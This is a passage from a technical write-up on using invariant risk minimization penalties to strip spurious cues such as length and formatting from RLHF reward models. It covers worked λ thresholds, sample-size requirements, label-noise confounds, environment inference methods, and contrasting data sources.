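Because the gradient is a single number, it can also be zero when the model's errors cancel. Suppose half of a source's pairs have a margin of 1, for which the model predicts a win rate of 73.1%, and half have a margin of 2, for which it predicts 88.1%. If the actual rate is 83.1% in both halves, the model is 10 points too low in the first and 5 points too high in the second. Weighted by the margins, these errors cancel, and the gradient is zero. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) describes this as a fundamental design flaw of IRM. When the final predictor is only a multiplier, the condition for a zero gradient contains an average that depends on the source's mix of outputs, so a zero gradient in two sources doesn't establish that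 the features mean the same thing in both.

### Why a shared bias leads back to pooled training

If every gradient is zero at the pooled optimum, the penalty can't improve on pooled training, whatever the value of λ. To prove this, let R(θ) be the average loss over the sources for a model with weights θ, and let P(θ) be the average of the squared gradients. Let θ* be the weights that minimize R.

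1. P is an average of squares, so it is never negative. For any weights θ and any λ ≥ 0, R(θ) + λP(θ) is therefore at least R(θ).
2. R(θ) is at least R(θ*), because θ* minimizes R.
3. If every gradient is zero at θ*, then P(θ*) = 0, and the penalized loss at θ* is exactly R(θ*).

No other weights have a lower penalized loss, so θ* is a minimum for every λ. The proof doesn't assume a linear model, so it also covers a fine-tuned language model. If the pooled optimum is unique, it is also the only solution of the penalized problem.

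The gradients of real datasets will rarely be exactly zero, but the argument extends to small ones. Let θ_λ be the weights that minimize the penalized loss. Their penalized loss is no higher than that of θ*, which gives

R(θ_λ) − R(θ*) ≤ λ·P(θ*).

The penalty can thus raise the ordinary loss by at most λ times the penalty's value at the pooled optimum. A developer who knows how much the loss would rise if the model stopped using a cue can use this inequality to find which values of λ are too small to remove that cue. The result is consistent with *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, which concludes that IRM can often be expected to do no better than pooled training.

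### One cue and three sources

Consider a reward model that knows only which response is longer and gives it a bonus a. In source e the longer response wins with probability p_e, so the gradient is

g_e = a·(σ(a) − p_e).

Let p̄ be the average of the win rates. Pooled training chooses the bonus s = log(p̄/(1 − p̄)), at which the model predicts p̄ in every source, and the gradient becomes

g_e = −s·(p_e − p̄).

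The penalty at the pooled optimum is then s²·V, where V is the variance of the win rates between sources.

With rates of 60%, 62% and 64%, the pooled bonus is 0.490. The gradients are +0.0098, 0 and −0.0098, and their squares average 0.000064. Using length lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.664, a gain of 0.029. Ignoring length would lose this gain but bring the penalty to zero, which lowers the total objective only if λ × 0.000064 exceeds 0.029, or λ exceeds about 455. Surface cues can lower the loss on real data too. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which works with the Skywork collection, notes that they predict the chosen response there.

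The last column of the table adds a second feature, correctness. The correct response wins 75% of the time in every source, and correctness and length are independent once the judge's choice is known. A reward model that ignores length therefore relies on correctness alone.

| Longer response wins | Penalty at the pooled optimum | Loss gain from length | λ needed, length only | λ needed, with correctness |
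|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 62%, 64% | 0.000064 | 0.029 | 455 | 1,100 |
| 56%, 56%, 59% | 0.000016 | 0.010 | 620 | 1,550 |
| 80%, 60%, 40% | 0.0044 | 0.020 | 4.6 | 11 |

The second row uses the length shares of HelpSteer3-Preference, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Adding correctness more than doubles the λ needed in every row.

In the length-only model, the λ needed is close to 1/(8V). When p̄ is near one half, s is about 4(p̄ − ½), the loss gain is about 2(p̄ − ½)², and the penalty is about 16(p̄ − ½)²·V. Dividing the loss gain by the penalty gives the λ needed, and the average bias cancels. The λ needed therefore depends on how much the judges' preferences for length vary between sources, and hardly at all on how strongly they favor length on average. Halving the spread between sources multiplies the λ needed by four.

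A λ of 455 or 1,100 is not unusually large. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* selects λ from values between 10,000 and 100,000 for its experiments with colored digits. But values of 1, 10 and 100 would probably have no visible effect on public helpfulness data. If the code averages the loss over three sources but sums the penalty, λ needs to be only a third of the value in the table.

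A λ above the threshold can shrink the bonus without removing it, because the thresholds compare two particular models and the best model can lie between them. With rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the best bonus is about 0.20 at λ = 4.6, half the pooled value of 0.405, and 0.014 at λ = 100. With rates of 60%, 62% and 64%, a λ of 100 lowers the bonus only from 0.490 to 0.480. The drop is small because, by the inequality above, a λ of 100 can raise the loss by at most 0.0064, while giving up length would raise it by 0.029.

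Even a λ well above 455 may fail, because training can get stuck. With λ = 455, the penalized loss is 0.693 at a bonus of zero and at the pooled bonus, but it rises to 0.774 at a bonus of 0.25, where the model has the wrong scale in all three sources. Training that starts from the pooled solution and moves in small downhill steps can't cross this hump, and would stop at a bonus of about 0.479 however large λ was. With rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, there is no hump, and a large λ moves the bonus smoothly toward zero.

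Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the IRMv1 objective isn't convex and that its result depends on the starting point. The usual recipe makes the problem worse here because it trains without a strong penalty for the first steps, so the model is already near the pooled solution when the strong penalty begins. A reward model has many more weights than this example, so there may be a path around the hump. Still, if a large λ has no effect after a warm-up, the run is worth repeating with the penalty on from the first step.

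### How many pairs it takes to see the difference

The win rates so far have been exact, but in practice a developer estimates them, and a difference of 2 points is hard to detect. A developer needs about 9,100 pairs per source to distinguish a rate of 62% from one of 64% with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists). Distinguishing 60% from 64% takes about 2,300 pairs per source, and distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80. A joint test of whether the three rates of 60%, 62% and 64% are equal needs about 2,800 pairs per source.

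Several datasets are large enough for that, but training estimates the gradient from one small batch at a time. At the pooled optimum, the contribution of a single pair has a variance of s²·p̄(1 − p̄), or 0.056, so the average over a batch of 64 pairs has a variance of 0.0009. If the code simply squares this average, the expected result is the true squared gradient plus the variance. The true squared gradient, which the penalty should measure, is 0.000064, so the variance is about 14 times as large.

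Besides making the penalty less precise, this extra term penalizes large margins of every kind, whether or not the sources differ. Suppose the longer response wins exactly 62% of the time in all three sources. The true penalty is zero, and by the proof above λ should have no effect. But with naive squaring and batches of 64, ignoring length beats the pooled solution once λ exceeds about 33. A developer would see the length bias shrink and conclude that the invariance penalty had worked. For a model that uses only correctness, with a win rate of 75% in every source, the same calculation gives a threshold of 37, so the naive penalty would suppress correctness almost as readily as length.

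Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by computing the gradient on two separate random batches from the same source and multiplying the results, instead of squaring the gradient from one batch. Because the errors in the two batches are independent, the expected value of the product is the square of the true gradient. Their sample code shuffles a single batch and puts alternate examples into two halves. The product can be negative in any one step, unlike a squared gradient, but this is harmless.

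The two-batch estimate removes the bias but leaves the random variation. With 64 pairs per source, split into halves of 32, the estimated penalty for the three sources has a standard deviation of about 0.0011 per step, more than 16 times the penalty's true value. For a fixed model, a developer would have to average about 1,100 such steps before the estimate was two standard errors above zero. That would take about 70,000 pairs per source, more than HelpSteer3-Preference contains.

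Using larger batches is much more efficient than taking more steps. While the noise dominates, doubling the batch size cuts the standard deviation of the product in half, because the errors in both halves of the batch shrink. Doubling the number of steps reduces it by only 29%. One batch of about 5,500 pairs per source would show the penalty as clearly as 1,100 small batches.

Training a language model with batches of that size takes a lot of compute, but a single measurement doesn't. A developer can run the pooled reward model once over held-out pairs from each source and calculate g_e with its standard error. If the gradients are indistinguishable from zero, there is little reason to expect the penalty to help. Held-out pairs are better for this than training pairs because *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that with too little data per source, the penalty can be close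 to zero for a predictor that isn't invariant.

### General guarantees about the amount of data

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives formulas for how many examples each method needs in total. Let H be the number of candidate models, L the largest possible loss on one example, and L′ the largest possible gradient on one example. Let ν be the excess loss that the developer tolerates and δ the tolerated probability of failure. Pooled training comes within ν of the lowest possible loss if the number of examples exceeds

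(8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ).

IRM has to do this too, and must also sort the candidates correctly into those that count as invariant and those that don't. It needs more than

max(16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ)

examples, where κ, as before, is the smallest gap between a candidate's penalty and the cutoff. The result holds for the logistic loss as well as for squared error.

In the length example, suppose the two candidates are the pooled model and the one that ignores length, and the cutoff is halfway between their penalties. For 95% confidence, the term with κ then requires about 675 million pairs if the win rates are 60%, 62% and 64%, and about 59,000 if they are 80%, 60% and 40%. The first number is far higher than necessary, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, while 9,100 pairs per source are enough to tell 62% from 64% directly. The ratio between the two numbers is still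 informative. κ is proportional to the variance of the win rates and enters the formula squared, so halving the spread between sources multiplies the requirement by 16.

Needing more data doesn't settle which method is better, because the two may be heading for different models. The paper separates two situations:

- *Covariate shift.* The sources contain different prompts and responses, but given the same pair, all judges would choose in the same way. Pooled training and IRM then arrive at the same model and need about the same amount of data, with no clear winner.
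- *Confounded or anti-causal data.* Some features are related to the label through a hidden common cause, or are themselves effects of the label, and the relation changes between sources. Pooled training then stays biased even with unlimited data. IRM comes within a distance √ε of the right model with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated penalty. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as much data.

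Helpfulness datasets whose judges favor length to the same degree are closer to covariate shift. The paper suggests that many human-labeled datasets are like this, as long as the groups who labeled them aren't very different.

The guarantee for the second situation covers squared error and linear or polynomial models. The authors corrected an error in the original proof, which Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai had pointed out, and report that their main findings haven't changed. For linear models, the guarantee also assumes general position at rank one, which requires 8,192 environments for 4,096 features. It therefore doesn't apply to three or four preference datasets, however many pairs they contain.

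The same team's experiments from 2020 show how the amount of data matters when two sources are enough. On the original Colored MNIST task, they varied the number of training images and measured the error on the test environment, where the color cue is reversed:

| Training images | Pooled training, test error | IRM, test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% |
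| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% |

IRM and pooled training perform almost equally well up to 5,000 images. IRM does better at 10,000 and is still improving at 60,000, even though the color's agreement with the label differs by 10 points between the two environments, more than three times the widest gap in length shares between the helpfulness datasets. In a version of the task with covariate shift, pooled training had an error of 8.2% at 60,000 images and IRM had an error of 9.6%.

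A newer paper offers a formula for the number of examples in each source. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the average source should contain at least

χ/(2ε²E) + κd/(εm)

examples. Here E is the number of sources, ε the tolerated excess loss and d a measure of how flexible the model is. The number m, which isn't the margin of a reward model here, measures how clearly the best rule separates the two labels. χ depends on the size of the loss and the required confidence, and κ is a logarithmic factor unrelated to the gap above. The first term shrinks as sources are added, but the second doesn't, so each source needs a minimum amount of data no matter how many there are. With the values that Zheng uses for illustration and ε = 0.1, four sources would need about 280 examples each, and the minimum is 50.

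The formula isn't reliable enough to plan with. It concerns pooled training, not IRM, and by the paper's own account no experiments support it. The proof also wrongly states that one model trained on all sources has an average training loss no higher than that of separate models trained on each source. The reverse is true, because each separate model only has to fit its own data. Suppose the longer response always wins in one source and always loses in the other. Two separate models make no errors, but any single rule based on length is wrong on half of the pairs. Yet the theorem implies that the pooled model's excess error approaches zero as the sources grow. The theorem fails when sources disagree, which is the only case where invariant learning is useful.

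The step from the theorem to the formula also drops a positive term, so the formula understates how many examples each source needs. With 280 examples in each of four sources, Zheng's bound on the excess loss is 0.146 rather than 0.1. Reaching 0.1 would take about 560 examples per source. It remains plausible that extra sources can't fully replace data within each source, but this paper doesn't prove it.

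### When sources differ only in label noise

A gradient clearly different from zero doesn't prove that the penalty has detected a cue, because judges in one source may make more mistakes than judges in another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators judge under time pressure and that comparisons may be ambiguous, so two reasonable annotators may disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that fatigue, task instructions and rater expertise also affect the labels. All of these factors probably vary between datasets.

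Suppose there is no cue, and the reward model uses only correctness. The correct response wins 80% of the time in the first source, 75% in the second and 70% in the third, because the judges are progressively less careful. The same algebra as for length gives a pooled bonus for correctness of 1.10 and a penalty of 0.0020, about 31 times the penalty for length with rates of 60%, 62% and 64%. Once λ exceeds about 65, a model that ignores correctness has a lower penalized loss than the pooled model.

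Arjovsky and colleagues allow noise to vary between environments, but their argument concerns regression. If Y is a number plus random error, a larger error doesn't change the average of Y for given inputs, so the best prediction stays the same. But a preference label has only two values, so more mistakes move the win rate toward 50% and change the best prediction. Kamath and colleagues also rely on equal label noise in every environment of their two-bit model.

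IRMv1 is especially sensitive to this kind of difference because it tests whether a different overall scale would fit each source better, and noisier labels require smaller margins. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports related problems from a controlled study, including that IRMv1 can become unstable when the best predictor changes slightly and that it has difficulties with scaling.

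When sources share a bias and also differ in noise, the penalty can remove the wrong feature. If the rates for correctness stay at 80%, 75% and 70%, and the longer response wins 62% of the time in all three sources, length passes the test perfectly while correctness fails. Once λ exceeds about 75, a model that uses only length has a lower penalized loss than the pooled model that uses both features.

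The result can be worse if less careful judges also rely more on length, which seems likely. Suppose the correct response wins 80%, 75% and 70% of the time in the three sources, and the longer response wins 60%, 62% and 64%. Length then predicts the winner better in the sources where correctness predicts it worse, so a weighted sum of the two can have nearly the right scale in every source. Pooled training gives a bonus of 1.10 for correctness and 0.49 for length. With λ = 10,000, the best model gives 0.32 for correctness and 0.77 for length. That model would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, and its penalty would be almost zero.

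A developer can distinguish noise from a cue by comparing the coefficients of the measured features in each source. If some judges click at random, all the coefficients for their source shrink by roughly the same factor, whereas a stronger taste for length mainly changes the length coefficient. A more direct check is to have several judges from each source compare the same pairs and see how often they disagree.

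## Adding environments by splitting data or building a contrasting source

A developer with too few sources, or sources that are too similar, can split the existing data into more groups, let an algorithm choose the groups, or build a new source in which the cues work differently. A new group helps remove a cue only if it adds a direction in which cue effects vary. Most splits add little such variation, but one source with neutral or reversed cues can make up for many missing sources.

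### Which splits add variety

Random splits add no variety, as Arjovsky and colleagues noted. If a developer divides 40,000 pairs into 100 random groups, the longer response's win rate will vary across groups with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That rate differs by only 3 points across the public helpfulness datasets, so chance differences between small groups can look like real ones. Mixing existing datasets in new proportions doesn't help either. The effects in a mixture are roughly weighted averages of the effects in its parts, so by the distance rule the mixture lies on the same flat surface as its parts.

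*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a test for constructed environments. It argues that a penalty on differences between environments does nothing unless the inputs predict which environment an example came from. To pass, some single feature must provide at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment (a coin flip carries 0.69). A random split correctly fails. For preference data, though, the test can mislead in both directions. A split between cooking prompts and abortion prompts would pass easily, even though judges may like long answers equally in both. Two groups of judges voting on the same responses would fail, even if their tastes were opposite.

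Finer splits leave fewer comparisons in each group, so a difference between groups must be larger to be detected. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) can be split in several ways because it records who rated each response, which of 21 models wrote it, and whether the conversation was unguided, about the participant's values, or about a controversy. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The published totals imply about 3.75 rated responses per opening prompt and about 22,000 comparisons, excluding those implied by the others. The table gives the smallest difference in win rate between two groups that reaches two standard errors when these comparisons are divided evenly.

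| Split | Groups | Comparisons per group | Smallest visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation type | 3 | about 7,300 | 1.7 points |
| UK and US samples | 2 | about 4,400 | 2.1 points |
| Topic | 22 | about 700 | 5.3 points |
| Pair of response models | 210 | about 105 | 14 points |
| Participant | 1,246 | about 15 | 37 points |

The topic row covers the 70% of prompts that Kirk and colleagues' clustering assigned to a topic. The participant row uses their balanced subset, and the second row uses the census-matched samples, which had 300 people each according to *PRISM-X* (2026). These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two responses always differ on the cue and that one person's ratings are independent. Only the first two splits could reveal a difference as small as 3 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that loss estimates from very small groups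 are noisy and that a model can overfit to them.

Some evidence suggests that conversation type and region matter. Kirk and colleagues found that the model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Among participants in Africa, mistral-7b ranked seven places higher than it did overall. These are preferences for models, not for cues, so they only suggest that cue effects differ too.

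PRISM is poorly suited to finding variation in length effects, because the researchers told the models to stay within 50 words. Scores still rose with extra characters and fell with refusals, but the features the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Splitting by collection wave would add little, since all the data came from a single month in 2023.

A split by response model should use only opening turns. After the opening turn, participants continued with whichever model they had rated highest, so in later turns each model's group contains only people who had already preferred it.

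Splitting Community Alignment by annotator is a better option. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varies between the dataset's annotators. The standard deviation was 0.42 for the choice between paragraphs and lists, and at most 0.22 for any other feature. In total, 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. If the effects are normally distributed, these figures imply that lists have an average effect of about +0.52 among annotators who prefer them and −0.23 among the rest. The effect therefore changes sign between the two groups, but the split adds only one direction. The second most divisive feature, whether a requested draft came as prose or as an outline, also concerned format.

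### Splits that depend on the label

A developer shouldn't group those annotators using the same votes that later train the reward model, because groups that depend on the label can make a good feature look unstable.

Suppose the correct response wins 75% of pairs, the longer one wins 62%, and the correct response is the longer one in 66% of pairs. If we split the pairs by whether the longer response won, the correct response wins 83% of pairs in the group where the longer one won and 62% in the other group. The judges followed the same rule in both groups, but the invariance penalty would count this difference against correctness. The split is harmless only if correctness and length are independent given the judge's choice, in which case the correct response wins 75% of pairs in both groups.

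Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *ZIN*. If an algorithm may form groups from the label, from the input and label together, or by assigning each example freely, some allowed grouping makes even the invariant features look unstable. They also rule out grouping by any direct cause or effect of the label. A rating of how much better the chosen response was is therefore unsuitable, since it comes from the same judgment as the label.

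Splitting the data by annotator is also questionable under this rule, because the person judging directly affects the choice. Annotator groups are suitable only if they value content equally and make mistakes equally often. Grouping annotators by age, education or held-out votes avoids reusing the training labels, but doesn't guarantee that the groups meet these conditions.

### Letting an algorithm infer the groups

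Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL for data with no environment labels.

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model, and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two groups, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariant method, using the inferred groups as environments.

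For a reward model, step 2 has a simple solution. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly push the gradient down, and pairs that it ranks wrongly push it up, so the penalty is largest when one group contains all the correctly ranked pairs and the other contains all the mistakes. If the reference model uses only length, one group contains the pairs that the longer response won, and the other contains the pairs that it lost. Creager and colleagues prove that this kind of split violates invariance as much as possible for a model that relies on a single cue.

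Early results were good. On Colored MNIST, EIIL had a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for pooled training. On the bird photographs of Waterbirds, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, using a final step that minimized the loss of the worst inferred group instead of IRM.

EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the cue. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, which changes whether color or shape predicts the label better. EIIL did well with more than 20% noise, when color was the better predictor. With less than 10% noise, the reference model learned shape instead, and EIIL failed.

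Preference data probably resemble the case where EIIL fails. Suppose again that the correct response wins 75% of pairs and the longer one 62%, but that correctness and length are independent given the choice. The pooled bonus for correctness is more than twice the one for length, so the reference model always ranks the correct response higher. EIIL would then put the pairs the correct response won in one group and the pairs it lost in the other. The correct response would win 100% of pairs in one group and 0% in the other, while the longer response would win 62% in both, so invariant training would discard correctness and keep length.

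A reference model that uses only length would avoid this. Creager and colleagues found that a hand-coded color predictor worked at every noise level. But a developer must already know the cue to build such a predictor.

### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin and colleagues show that no algorithm can solve this problem from inputs and labels alone. In their example, two binary features agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time in the pooled data. At least two explanations fit:

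- The first feature agrees 75% of the time in both environments, while the second agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- The second feature agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while the first agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Both cases produce exactly the same pooled data but have different invariant features. A method without environment labels must choose the same feature in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues tested this with Colored MNIST and a variant in which color is the invariant feature.

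| Method | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, color invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Their own method, ZIN, requires extra information about each example, such as its date or location. Using only this information, it learns to divide the examples in the way that gives the largest invariance penalty. For this to work, the invariant features must stay invariant under every division the information allows, and each cue must vary under at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient when the learner selects among observed features.

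Giving ZIN more information about each example improved its accuracy, while the number of groups it inferred had relatively little effect. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to recognize a smile, and gender was the cue. With one extra annotation per photograph, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's worst accuracy was 47.6%, no better than pooled training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given each person's gender.

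For preference data, the auxiliary information ZIN uses would be topic, date, language or response model. But ZIN can only separate environments that are already in the data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the training environments as mixtures of linearly independent base environments. If length has the same effect in every base environment, no split of the data will reveal that effect as spurious.

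### Inferred groups in language model training

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies inferred groups to RLHF, but in the stage after reward-model training. The method sorts a language model's responses into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, then trains the language model to raise the average reward while narrowing that difference. On harder examples, it also reduces the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

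The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. Against ordinary RLHF with a drift penalty, the method won 29.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, tied 63.8% and lost 6.7%. Without the group-invariant part, it won 23.4% and lost 19.5%. Human judges gave similar results for the full method.

The groups therefore seem useful for training the language model, but they don't help remove a cue from the reward. Zheng and colleagues equalize average rewards between groups, not the relation between features and human choices. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model can reach equal rewards in both groups by writing longer ones.

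Newer methods replace the missing partition with other assumptions or data. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) claim that a learner can identify the non-spurious variables behind preferences even without a stand-in measure of the spurious ones. This need not contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because Ng and colleagues assume that a particular process generates the data, which can rule out explanations that the data alone leave open. The guarantee holds only if real preference data follow that process.

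Ye and colleagues train a reward model without partitioning the data. Their method is called PRISM but is unrelated to the PRISM dataset. They describe several shortcuts as families of transformations of a response, and train the reward to be invariant to them. A developer would have to know which shortcuts to describe.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) introduces DIAL, which adds unlabeled data from the setting where the reward model will be used. In one test, the model had to pick the odd one out from five foods. A model trained only on lists of four fruits and one other food could learn to choose whatever isn't a fruit. Such models often did no better than guessing on other kinds of food, while models trained with DIAL learned the intended rule. But unlabeled responses can't show whether judges in the new setting like long answers, so DIAL may not help with length.

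### One contrasting source in place of many

A developer who can list the cues may need only two sources, however many cues there are. In the linear model with equal variances, a composite cue survives only if it has the same effect in every source. If μ lists the cue effects in the first source and p lists the composite's weights, the composite's effect there is p·μ.

- If all the cue effects in the second source are zero, every composite has an effect of zero there. A composite with equal effects in both sources must satisfy p·μ = 0, so it predicts nothing in either.
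- If the effects in the second source are exactly reversed, the composite's effect there is −p·μ. The two are equal only if p·μ = 0.

This doesn't contradict the requirement for more than d_e environments, because a zero or reversed vector isn't linearly independent of the first.

The table shows the results of checking this with a first source whose effects are 0.5 for length and 0.3 for formatting. The last two columns give the weights on length and formatting when the two sources are the same size.

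| Second source | Cue strength that survives | Pooled training | Invariance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.581 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 1.04 and 0.52 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.46 and 0.28 | 0 and 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.3) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the neutral source, if a model uses only the two cues, ignoring both is better than the pooled solution once λ reaches about 8. With the reversed source, pooled training already ignores both cues.

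Zhou and colleagues' eigenvalue test would reject both pairs of sources, because the two sources in each pair don't differ on some mixture of length and formatting. That mixture is harmless here because it has no effect in either source. Zhou and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation is structured.

The contrasting source doesn't have to be perfectly neutral. The surviving cue strength can't exceed the cue strength in that source, because the source is itself a point on the flat surface. If an attempt at a neutral source ends up at (0.1, −0.05), the surviving strength is 0.10, and the composite would pick the chosen response 54% of the time, compared with 72% when the second source is (0.4, 0.5).

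Adding a contrasting source also makes a weak penalty more effective. For the three helpfulness datasets, adding an equally large source in which the longer response wins 50% of pairs lowers the λ needed for a length-only model from about 620 to about 116. If the longer response wins 44% of pairs in the added source, the required λ falls to about 38.

Existing safety datasets aren't a ready-made substitute. PKU-SafeRLHF reverses the length effect but not the formatting effect. It also conflicts with other datasets on refusals, which a developer may want the reward model to keep.

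### How to build a neutral or reversed source

The responses in a contrasting source need to differ in length about as much as those in the other source, but the longer one should win only half the time. Pairs of equal length don't work, because a length bonus cancels out in every such pair and the penalty can't detect it. In the Gaussian model with a length effect of 0.5 in the first source, adding a second source of equal-length pairs leaves the length weight at its full value of 1.0, and the penalty is zero.

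One way to achieve this is to select pairs from an existing dataset, matching each pair in which the preferred response is about 100 words longer with one in which it is about 100 words shorter. If the longer response is preferred in 56% of pairs, this keeps at most 88% of the dataset. With five independent cues of that strength, matching each pair with one in which all five cues are reversed keeps at most 78%. Fewer pairs will remain in practice, because exact opposites are scarce.

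Selecting pairs this way depends on the label, so it can affect other features. In the earlier example where the correct response was longer in 66% of pairs, balancing length lowers the correct response's win rate from 75% to about 72%. This change is small, but it would increase the penalty on correctness.

Adding text allows more control when the cue is a set phrase. To test its reward model, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) created a bias in HH-RLHF by adding a flattering prefix to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the prefix, that response is the chosen one 94% of the time. The same procedure can remove a bias by using equal percentages, or reverse it by swapping the two, which lowers the 94% to 6%.

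To build a contrasting source for length or formatting, the developer has to rewrite responses. A language model can condense the chosen response and expand the rejected one without changing their substance, and the developer can keep the original label. The model should rewrite both responses, because its style will become a new cue if it rewrites only one. Someone also has to check that condensing didn't remove useful content, since the original label might then be wrong.

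New judgments are safer but cost more. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. For 1,500 participants, that would be about £15,750, or £0.23 per rated response. At that rate, judging 5,000 rewritten pairs once each, with two responses per pair, would cost about £2,300, before platform fees and the cost of rewriting. Judging alone could be cheaper, because the PRISM participants also filled in a survey and wrote their own prompts, but having several people judge each pair would multiply the cost.

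### Why not train on the balanced data directly?

A developer with a balanced source could train on it without the invariance penalty. This is a serious objection, because ordinary training on balanced data has no λ to tune and can't get stuck between the pooled and invariant solutions.

The best argument for using the invariance constraint is that the contrasting source may be small. Suppose a developer has 36,000 pairs with effects of (0.5, 0.3) and 4,000 pairs with the effects reversed. Pooled training gives weights of about 0.71 for length and 0.43 for formatting, which removes less than a third of the bias. The invariance constraint removes all of it and can, in principle, still use all 40,000 pairs to learn about content. Training only on a neutral source of 4,000 pairs would also remove the bias, but the standard errors for content features would be about 3.2 times as large as with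 40,000.

However, the developer could count each reversed pair nine times. The two sources would then have equal weight, and pooled training would ignore both cues. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the result would be as precise as training on about 14,400 equally weighted pairs. The penalty's possible advantage is therefore the difference between 14,400 and 40,000 pairs. This advantage shrinks as the contrasting source grows, and it would disappear with ten times as many reversed pairs.

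Neither weighted training nor the penalty removes the bias from a cue that the developer didn't list. If judges in both sources also favor jargon with an effect of 0.4, the cue effects are (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) in one source and (0, 0, 0.4) in the other, and the full jargon bias remains. Since the developer has to list the cues either way, the penalty loses its main advantage, which was not needing a list. Weighted training is the better first choice, and the penalty is worth trying only when the contrasting source is small and expensive to enlarge.

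## Testing whether the penalty changed what the reward model learned

An invariance penalty usually falls during training, but this doesn't show that the reward model has dropped a cue. The model can also bring the penalty close to zero by memorizing its training pairs, learning to recognize which source a pair came from, or giving every response nearly the same score. To tell these apart, a developer needs pairs that the model hasn't seen.

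### How memorization makes the penalty vanish

A pair with margin m contributes −m·σ(−m) to its source's gradient. Suppose a model ranks every training pair in a source correctly, always by the same margin:

| Margin | Loss | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.238 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

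The penalty depends only on the margins, so it is the same whether the model reached a margin of 10 by judging correctness, counting words or memorizing individual pairs.

Suppose a model is trained on the three sources in which the longer response wins 60%, 62% and 64% of the time. It gives length the pooled bonus of 0.490 and also memorizes every training pair, so that each has a margin of 10. Its penalty is 0.0000002 on the training pairs and 0.000064, about 300 times as large, on new pairs it hasn't memorized, although the length bonus is the same on both.

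Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any model with zero training loss solves both the original IRM problem and IRMv1, whatever features it uses. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so reward models can only approach this case, and the table shows how quickly they can do so. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) give a version for small losses in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, where the squared gradient in every source is at most 2L times the total training loss, and L measures how fast the gradient changes as the outputs are scaled up.

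Lin and colleagues also saw this on Colored MNIST. They trained a small network on the pooled data and tracked the IRM penalty without applying it. The penalty rose while the network learned the color cue, then fell to zero as the network memorized the images. At that point, 60–70% of its test predictions were still vulnerable to a change of color. When they applied IRM penalties, the penalties also fell to zero, and 20–40% of predictions were still vulnerable.

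Memorization is easier with less data, and these test accuracies from 2022 show the effect:

| Training images | Pooled training | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | Training without the color cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

Bayesian IRM estimates a probability distribution over final predictors for each source and another for the pooled data. It penalizes the features if a source's own distribution fits that source better than the pooled distribution does. It performed much better than IRMv1, but the tests used small image classifiers and one constructed cue.

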